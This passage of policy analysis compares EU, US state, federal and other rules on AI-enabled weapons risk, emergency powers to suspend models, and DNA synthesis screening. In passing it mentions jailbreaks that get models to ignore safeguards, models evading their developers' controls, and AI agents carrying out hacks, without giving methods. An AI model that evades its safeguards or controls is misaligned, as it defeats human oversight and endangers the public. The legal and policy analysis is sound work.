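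The CBRN entry covers the risk of enabling "attacks or accidents". This includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved". The entry applies to both weapons and dangerous materials, at every stage from design through acquisition to use.

The Code covers two kinds of uplift, lower barriers and greater impact. A chatbot that coaches a beginner through basic laboratory technique lowers a barrier, even if none of its advice is at an expert's level. A model that helps a trained team make a weapon deadlier, when the team could already make the weapon without it, increases the potential impact without lowering the barrier. President Biden's order would probably not have covered the second case, and a developer could argue that the state laws don't cover the first.

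Because the Code's CBRN entry refers to accidents, it can apply to users who mean no harm. If a researcher follows a model's mistaken advice and a pathogen escapes from the laboratory, the entry applies, but the weapons clause in the American state laws doesn't, because nobody has made a weapon. The entry also includes the word "acquisition", so it covers the case of a stolen weapon, while it is doubtful that SB 53 does.

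"Significantly" is about as vague as "material". Under the Code, readers in doubt should consider the probability and severity of harm, which helps a little. The Code has no public-information exclusion. A signatory could still argue that a model that only repeats textbooks does not lower any barrier, but that argument would depend on the model's effect on users, not on where the text first appeared.

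The Code also lets signatories compare their models with those of rivals. It suggests studying what other models on the market can do, and it exempts a model from the security commitments if a more capable one is free to download. This is more realistic about what one company can change than the American approach, which does not count other foundation models as public sources. But it also makes a new dangerous model look less significant when others are already on the market.

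### Risk tiers and the decision to release

To assess weapons risk, a signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a percentage or a word such as "moderate". The Code lists human uplift studies as one possible testing method.

The signatory then compares the results with the "systemic risk tiers" in its own safety framework. A tier is a level of capability, much like Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. The signatory must define tiers for CBRN risks. These must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. In the framework, the signatory must also set out the safeguards for each tier and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached.

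When the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for tests that failed to draw out the model's full abilities, later improvements to the model, and users who get around the safeguards. A signatory that relied on the Active Site trial, for example, would struggle to justify a decision based only on the central estimate of 1.42. It should at least ask whether the risk would still be acceptable at 2.62, the top of the interval, and then allow for its own model being newer.

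The Code's examples of rigorous testing include large enough samples and a check of statistical power, so a small trial that finds no uplift is weak support for releasing a model. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one that has already passed or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluators.

If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not go ahead. It has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

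The Code doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, though, so a company could choose lenient tiers. The main check is that the company must justify its tiers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and give it the unredacted framework. The company must also send the office a report on each model that explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that justification would fail.

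Who makes the judgement inside the company also matters. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives companies a checklist for dividing up responsibility for risk. Under the Code's standard arrangement, a large signatory assigns risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. That executive has less reason to excuse a bad result on a weapons-related test just before a launch.

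### Companies that did not sign

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Other companies with covered models have the same four duties under Article 55. Until they have a European technical standard to follow, they must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

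A non-signatory could therefore describe weapons risk in its own words and use something other than tiers. It would have to persuade the Commission that its method was adequate, probably by comparison with the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act.

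### Four differences from the American state laws

Unlike the American state laws, the European definition of the risk contains no casualty figure, so developers don't have to forecast whether an attack would hurt 45 people or 55. But it is less clear whether the definition covers small attacks, since a developer could argue that a poisoning with ten victims has no significant impact on the EU market.

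The difference is greater once harm has occurred, because a single death or serious harm to one person's health can make an event a "serious incident" under the Act. The AI system must have led to the harm "directly or indirectly", which is a looser link than the American "materially contribute". The Commission has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but the law firm Freshfields points out that it covers only high-risk AI systems (a separate category in the Act), not general-purpose models. The Code has the most specific rules for general-purpose models. A signatory must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved.

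The table compares the Code with SB 53 for five invented cases. In each, a frontier model gave decisive help or advice.

| Case | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A biological attack kills 60 people | Report within 15 days | Report within 10 days |
| A poisoner seriously injures 40 people on a train | Probably no report | Report within 15 days |
| A poisoner kills one person | No report | Report within 10 days |
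| A researcher follows bad advice and falls seriously ill | No report, because there is no weapon | Report within 15 days |
| The police arrest a plotter before he releases anything | No report | No incident report, but the company may have to update its risk assessment |

New York and Illinois require companies to report an attack that reaches their threshold within 72 hours, so the EU covers many more incidents but often gives companies longer to report them. Under the Code, the arrested plotter's case is a "near miss" and doesn't require an incident report. But if it undermines the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, the company must revise its report on the model and send the new version to the AI Office. The AI Office could therefore learn about a foiled plot that the company wouldn't have to report to any American state.

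Article 55 of the AI Act also differs from SB 53 by requiring developers to reduce the risk regardless of what they promised in their frameworks. A company that honestly published alarming weapons results and then did nothing about them would probably comply with SB 53 if its framework permitted the release, but it would break the AI Act.

The EU has a regulator that can examine the model itself. The maximum fine for a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. But the public may learn less in Europe, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments for each new frontier model, while the Code requires public summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

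### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can now demand documents and information and, if these are insufficient, evaluate a model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission also claims the power to withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

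Cyberattacks provided the first test, as they did in California. At the end of July, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their models' break-ins before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt, so it covers the kind of incident that fell below California's threshold.

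In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed this in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the companies. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab48, however, reports that the questions to more than 30 companies were about safety and security. The accounts may overlap, because Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

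The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser, Mätzler reports. The Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine, a finding of breach or a restriction on any model. None of the published accounts mentions a question specifically about biological weapons, though the questions on outside evaluation would presumably involve some weapons tests.

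### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of systems above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to send the results to the science ministry (Article 32). A presidential decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure used in the United States. The Act does not define weapons risk, so developers must infer that "risks" include biological weapons. It mentions nuclear facilities only as one of the sensitive settings in which companies use AI, not in connection with AI helping someone build a weapon. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

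China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued as guidance in 2024, describes the danger clearly but makes no one legally responsible for it. It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain or use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. This wording is very close to that of President Biden's order a year earlier. The framework also advises developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training, which none of the American state laws requires. A second version, from September 2025, adds a warning that terrorists could use AI to acquire this knowledge and defeat existing controls on weapons. Neither version sets a casualty figure or a fine.

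The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, so it has no legal definition of the risk for developers to apply. Its Biological Weapons Act 1974 bans agents and equipment that lack a peaceful purpose, but would probably be as hard to use against an AI company as the US criminal laws on weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models with the developers' cooperation. The experts who drafted the EU code's safety chapter cited the institute as an example for Brussels, because it had hired leading specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind even though it "does not even have regulation to enforce". They wanted the EU's own AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. In September 2026 the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

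## When could the US government stop a model because of weapons risk?

Congress has not passed a law specifically to let federal officials stop an AI model because it might help someone build a weapon, though several bills would create that power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, but it cited foreign military intelligence, not weapons assistance.

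An official who misreads a law that lets the government stop an AI model could take a product away from hundreds of millions of people, or leave a dangerous one available. The law therefore needs to specify how strong the evidence and how imminent the harm must be, who gives the order, and who can overturn it.

### Weighing benefits against risks

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) sets one test for outside inspectors and another for the Commerce Secretary. The inspectors, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the text the House published in July 2026, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both.

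For biological weapons, whether the government could stop a model depends heavily on how many people an attack would kill. Suppose a model brings $20 billion of benefits a year and adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack. At $13 million per life, close to the figure US transport regulators use, an attack that would kill 10,000 people gives an expected loss of about $0.5 billion a year, and the model passes easily. If the attack would kill 10 million, the expected loss is about $520 billion a year and the model fails.

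Uplift trials don't predict death tolls or measure a model's benefits, so two careful inspectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The test also allows a model to be more dangerous if it is more useful. That is easy to defend for a model that speeds up vaccine research, but the bill leaves open whether the developer's profits count as a benefit.

Only "very large" developers need an inspector, meaning those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the previous three years. The developer hires the inspector, which could encourage leniency. But the Commerce Department licenses inspectors, and its rules must provide for revoking an inspector's licence if models it approved turn out to lack acceptable mitigation. An inspector can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

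An inspector that finds a weakness recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The bill penalises a developer that doesn't respond but does not expressly require it to follow the advice, although later regulations could. If the weakness also poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", the inspector must refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours.

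### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model, including one from a developer too small to need an inspector. An order could therefore come before release, and it could be partial. If a model's only serious danger was in virology, the Secretary could limit virology questions to vetted laboratories and leave other uses unrestricted.

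The process has up to four steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides there is no time. The order lasts 45 days at most.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, which an officer chosen by the Secretary may run. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
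3. The Secretary issues a final order with a written finding that sets out the facts. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.
4. The developer challenges the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A company could therefore lose its main product for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

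The bill does not define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the phrase for information that supports a reasonable belief, which is less than a plaintiff needs to win an ordinary civil case. If courts borrowed that meaning, a developer's own published warning about biological weapons might supply much of the evidence the Secretary needs. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding, but only if the Secretary had already published methods for judging the risk, and the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any.

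### What does "imminent" require?

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, so "present or impending" describes the risk, not the attack. A model that gives real help with a pathogen creates a present risk as soon as people can use it, even if nobody attacks for years.

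A developer would argue for a narrower reading, in which an attack must be close. In ordinary speech, an imminent danger is one about to cause harm. *Bond* offers some support for relying on that meaning, because the Supreme Court considered the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" even though Congress had defined the term.

How useful the power would be against biological weapons depends on which reading is right. If "imminent" means that an attack is close, the evidence will usually concern one plotter, and the sensible response is to close that person's account and call the police. Shutting the model down for everyone would add little. The more general danger that some future user will get help from the model would not be imminent until someone was ready to attack.

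Under the wider reading, the Secretary could act against almost any leading model, because OpenAI and Anthropic already accept that their best models may help people create known biological threats. The companies would have to argue that their safeguards reduce the remaining risk to less than a "material" one.

One realistic case falls between these extremes. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, that reliably produces dangerous biological advice. No attack is close, but the risk has risen sharply within a day, and a short suspension would give the developer time to fix the model. The bill's wording probably covers this case, although a law that required a particular attack to be close would not.

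### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Under the draft, according to CNA's account of the report, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a cyberattack, a model evading its developer's controls, or the creation or release of a biological weapon.

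That list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, presumably because biological weapons have dominated the debate. But Amazon's planning trial found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Under the reported wording, the government could not stop a model that helped someone contaminate a port with radioactive material, even if the damage exceeded $1 billion.

The draft would also shift the decision to a federal judge in Washington, who would rule on suspension requests from the Commerce Department. CNA reports that the draft forbids any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model. Outside evaluators would have to tell Commerce about any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment, much as under the FRONTIER Act. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

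A judge has less reason than a cabinet secretary to favour or punish a particular company, and federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. But a judge with no training in biology would have to assess a classified or heavily redacted test of a model's abilities, probably while experts disagreed about it, and might understandably defer to the government.

Anthropic has an interest in limiting a power that the US government had used against it four months earlier. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

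### Other bills

Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push the AI Kill Switch Act in the new Congress. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when the systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. As described, the Secretary could use this power only after a system had caused harm. A shutdown could still help if an AI agent were attacking computer networks. But if a chatbot's advice had already led to an epidemic, a shutdown might prevent another attack but could not stop the epidemic.

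The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing a model. The programme would look for incidents such as loss of control and the use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists. If a developer refused to take part, the government could keep its model off the market without proving that the model was dangerous.

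Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed the SAFE AI Act as part of a wider framework. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes a process for testing and verifying models, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a ban on software meant to bypass AI safety controls. The firm mentions no power to stop a model, but the ban could reduce weapons risk, since a jailbreak can quickly make a well-protected model dangerous.

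| Proposal | Harm it names | When the power applies | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | CBRN and cyber weapons, some unsupervised conduct, evading control | "Present or impending" risk | Commerce Secretary, with court review later |
| Anthropic's draft | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, evading control | Foreseeable and imminent risk | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
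| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain catastrophic incidents | When a system causes one | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Use as a weapon by adversaries or terrorists, loss of control and others | Before release, if the developer avoids testing | Congress, through a ban in the statute |
| Warner's SAFE AI Act | No specific weapons harm described | No stop power described | Not applicable |

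### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not verify the nationality of so many users.

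Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" notice, a private letter telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. As legal authority, the letter cited section 744.22 of the export rules, which concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

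Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use or obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The stated ground was therefore not weapons assistance, though a weapons ground had seemed plausible before the letter became public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that Commerce can send these notices about activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and has often done so for semiconductor exports to China.

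A jailbreak of Fable 5 appears to have prompted the order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had seen the technique find only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. This account comes from the company under the order, but the letter gave no technical details that would contradict it.

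The letter did not rely on a more serious warning Anthropic had published earlier that month about how Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could help weapons-makers.

The order's legal basis was weak in at least one respect. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a person who uses a chatbot receives answers, not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But export rules don't count sharing finished software as this kind of export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), however, called the authority "plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, though he thought the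 facts were murky.

In a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the statute's consultation and public notice steps for emerging technology, and what facts supported a finding about military intelligence.

After two weeks Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, citing progress in talks with Anthropic. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks in all, according to CNA. Meanwhile OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Fortune (2026) reports that the company did so at the administration's request, so the government didn't need a formal order to delay the wider release.

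### Would the new bills have prevented it?

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A court could block an order that ignored the procedure. This provision seems to be a response to the June suspension, but it might not have covered that suspension, because Lutnick's letter gave a different ground.

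The Commerce Department could argue that diversion to foreign spies is not a catastrophic risk and keep using export controls. The developer's best answer is that the rule also applies when catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the government's reason. A judge would then have to work out the government's real motive from a confidential letter, and courts usually defer to officials in national security cases.

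Anthropic's draft might close this gap. If its ban on suspensions by other officials applies whatever reason they give, they could not avoid it by relabelling the risk. But a ban that broad would also prevent the government from using export controls to stop a model for a sound reason that the draft omits, such as help with a chemical weapon.

Even if the FRONTIER Act had applied in June, the suspension might have ended before the developer had any right to ordinary judicial review, because a suspension of under three weeks could take place entirely under a provisional order. The act would still have required Lutnick to state a preliminary basis for the order, give the conditions for lifting it and send a copy to Congress within three days.

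### Acting too late or acting arbitrarily

The main argument for a broad power to stop models is that biological attacks come with little warning. A plotter might get advice from a model in January and attack in September, and would still have that advice if the government suspended the model in August. If the developer had published the weights, copies would also keep working on other people's computers. Officials who wait until an attack is close may therefore be too late to prevent it by suspending the model.

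Opponents of a broad power point to the June order. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says all software has flaws that need fixing and asks whether the government can now shut down an American AI company whenever someone finds one. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticises the administration for choosing its "fastest and least answerable" instrument only ten days after adopting a voluntary system for reviewing models. The think tank CEPA noted that the order also hurt people who use the models to defend computer networks.

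The order looked worse because the government and Anthropic had been in dispute for months over limits on military use of the company's models. Just Security reported speculation that officials were singling the company out. Nobody has shown that this was the motive, but the public cannot rule it out from a secret letter with no technical findings. The same would be true of a similar letter that mentioned biological weapons.

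In its statement on the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process "grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing for four risks, including biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

The best way to address both concerns is probably to let officials quickly impose brief, narrow restrictions on limited evidence, but require much more evidence for a long or complete shutdown. The FRONTIER Act mostly does this. Its weak point is that a judge may have no say for up to 45 days. The need for speed justifies letting the Secretary act first, but it doesn't justify such a long wait, because judges routinely review urgent orders within days.

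Imminence is also a poor trigger for weapons risk. A more workable trigger would be whether a model gives substantial help with a weapon, as measured by a published test, and whether its safeguards still work. Officials could check both before anyone planned an attack, and a company could contest both with evidence. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department publish such a test, though the finding would still have to use the word "imminent".

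### What would happen to state laws?

The bills would also affect the state laws through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The first version, a 269-page draft from June 2026 by Rep. Obernolte and Rep. Trahan, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The two representatives later split the draft into 11 bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

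The July text of the FRONTIER Act would preempt state law more narrowly, but with no time limit. States could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers about incident reporting, outside audits or the disclosure of catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the clause's targets. States might argue that the word "new" spares laws already in force, but the sponsors plainly meant to override those laws, and the clause bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them.

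The bill would preserve generally applicable state laws that don't target AI developers, so California could probably continue its public nuisance case against OpenAI. The bill's list of preempted subjects also leaves out whistleblower protection.

Neither is a ban on dangerous releases, so a state that copied SB 1047's ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk, without its audits and reports, could argue that the clause did not apply. On the clause's wording alone, a state would have more freedom to ban a release than to require a report about it. Developers would reply that a state ban conflicts with the federal emergency procedure, and a court might agree.

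*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan was reworking the bill in November so that it would override only state laws less stringent than the federal one. The federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would then probably override California's 15-day deadline, while a state with a lower casualty threshold could keep it. A state law that required reports about more kinds of incident but allowed more time to file them would be harder to compare with the federal one, so the final text would need to specify whether courts compare whole laws or single provisions.

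Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, including California's. The company had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so its position depends on whether its draft would count as a strong federal law.

### After the November 2026 elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Obernolte had told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of the package could reach a floor vote in December. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

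Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, so Trahan's version is more likely to advance than the July text. She may pursue it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, but his support would still help because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

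The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 as a state senator. According to Crowell & Moring, his proposals for federal law include independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them.

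## How do the AI laws fit with controls on pathogens, synthetic DNA and exports?

The AI laws mostly concern information someone might get from a model. An attacker also needs equipment and either a pathogen or the DNA to make one, and other laws control some of those things. Most of those other laws are also easier to apply, because an inspector can check whether a laboratory has registered or a supplier screens its orders without anyone having to forecast whether an attack would injure more than 50 people.

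| Control | What it acts on | What triggers a duty | Who has the duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State AI laws | Advice and actions of general-purpose models | Computing power, then a risk of mass casualties or huge damage | AI developers |
| Synthesis screening | Synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines that make them | An order | Suppliers and, under federal policy, some buyers |
| Select agent rules | Listed pathogens and toxins | Possession, use or transfer | Laboratories |
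| Export controls | Listed goods, software and know-how, plus help for known weapons programmes | A transfer abroad or to a foreigner | Exporters |

The AI laws and the controls on materials both become relevant when someone acts on a model's advice. Suppose a plotter asks a chatbot for help and then orders synthetic DNA. The AI company and the DNA supplier can each see only their own dealings with the plotter, which might look innocent alone, and no American law appears to require them to compare what they know. The FBI could connect the two only if both companies had become suspicious and reported it. Pooling their records would probably reveal more plots, but it would also seriously intrude on privacy, because nearly all the records would concern ordinary scientists.

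### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists usually buy synthetic DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they want. Some make it themselves with a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that prints DNA in the laboratory. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies like his screen orders. They compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

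Screening of synthetic DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. Private companies developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, after scientists showed in 2002 that they could build a virus chemically (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Many suppliers now follow a common industry protocol, but Gammack calls this "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so suppliers that skip it may take business from those that screen.

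The federal government tried to change this through its research grants. The White House science office (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) under President Biden's executive order on AI. The framework made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health preparedness agency (ASPR). Grant holders were to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from companies that followed the framework.

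In May 2025, after cancelling the AI order, President Trump gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. OSTP missed the deadline. After more than 400 days, Senator Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, wrote to OSTP's director to ask whether a new framework existed (Ossoff, 2026).

The White House finally issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

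- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.
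- Violators can lose their funding immediately and may not receive more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who use their own money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes it will lead suppliers to screen everybody anyway, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

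### California makes guidance compulsory

California's AB 1864, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies regardless of who is paying. A supplier may not make synthetic DNA in the state, or sell it to a customer there, unless it follows the federal framework and publishes a statement that it does. Makers of benchtop synthesis machines have the same duty. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), adopts the framework as OSTP revised it in September 2024. Later federal versions do not change the state's requirements unless the legislature amends the law.

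The framework often uses "should" in its guidance for suppliers. AB 1864 makes those items mandatory, while anything only "encouraged" remains a recommendation. This was a quick way to turn guidance into law, but people who write guidance rarely choose each "should" as carefully as they would a legal duty. For example, suppliers should be able to detect suspicious patterns across a customer's orders. That is a sensible aim, but AB 1864 doesn't specify how often a system may miss such a pattern before the supplier has broken the law.

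Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $5,000 a day. A supplier that violated the law for a year could therefore owe about $1.8 million.

Five weeks after Newsom signed AB 1864, the White House replaced the framework that the law had made compulsory. A supplier with federally funded customers in California will have to follow both the old framework and the new federal policy. Following both is probably manageable at first, because the new policy is stricter in several respects, but later federal changes could make it harder. But because California's law is tied to the old version, no president can weaken it by rewriting a White House document.

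Supporters of an earlier version of the bill told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that it would let the state health department adopt newer federal guidelines (*Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers*, 2026). The final law omits that power.

Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, AB 70, in 2021. He objected to how it funded a new state programme and questioned whether a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best approach. AB 1864 avoids the funding problem by creating no programme. Suppliers vouch for themselves, and nobody has to check their statements unless the attorney general investigates. The bill drew no recorded opposition in the committee, and Anthropic supported it.

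### A national rule, and who wants one

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, or S. 3741, would create a national screening requirement. Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it in January 2026. The Commerce Department would have one year to write binding rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to people in the United States, and would have to set up audits that include adversarial tests at random intervals. An individual who broke the rules could owe up to $500,000, and a company up to $750,000.

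The bill makes several concessions to research. Universities and similar institutions with good records could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless sequences would be exempt from customer checks. Commerce would have to review the rules at least every two years. The rules would replace voluntary federal guidelines. The bill doesn't mention state law, so it probably wouldn't preempt AB 1864.

A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Like the AI bills, H.R. 10197 and S. 3741 will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass one law early in the next Congress. It also wants that law to cover sales to foreign customers, which S. 3741 as introduced would not.

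The chief executive of Google DeepMind also signed the AI companies' June 2026 letter asking Congress for mandatory screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories also wanted suppliers to record orders and exactly what they sold, which could help investigators after an attack.

AI companies give up little by supporting this, because the duties would fall on another industry. Some DNA suppliers want the duties too. Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed the letter, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and Senator Cotton's office lists Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the supporters of S. 3741. A supplier that already screens has a commercial reason to want its competitors to screen too.

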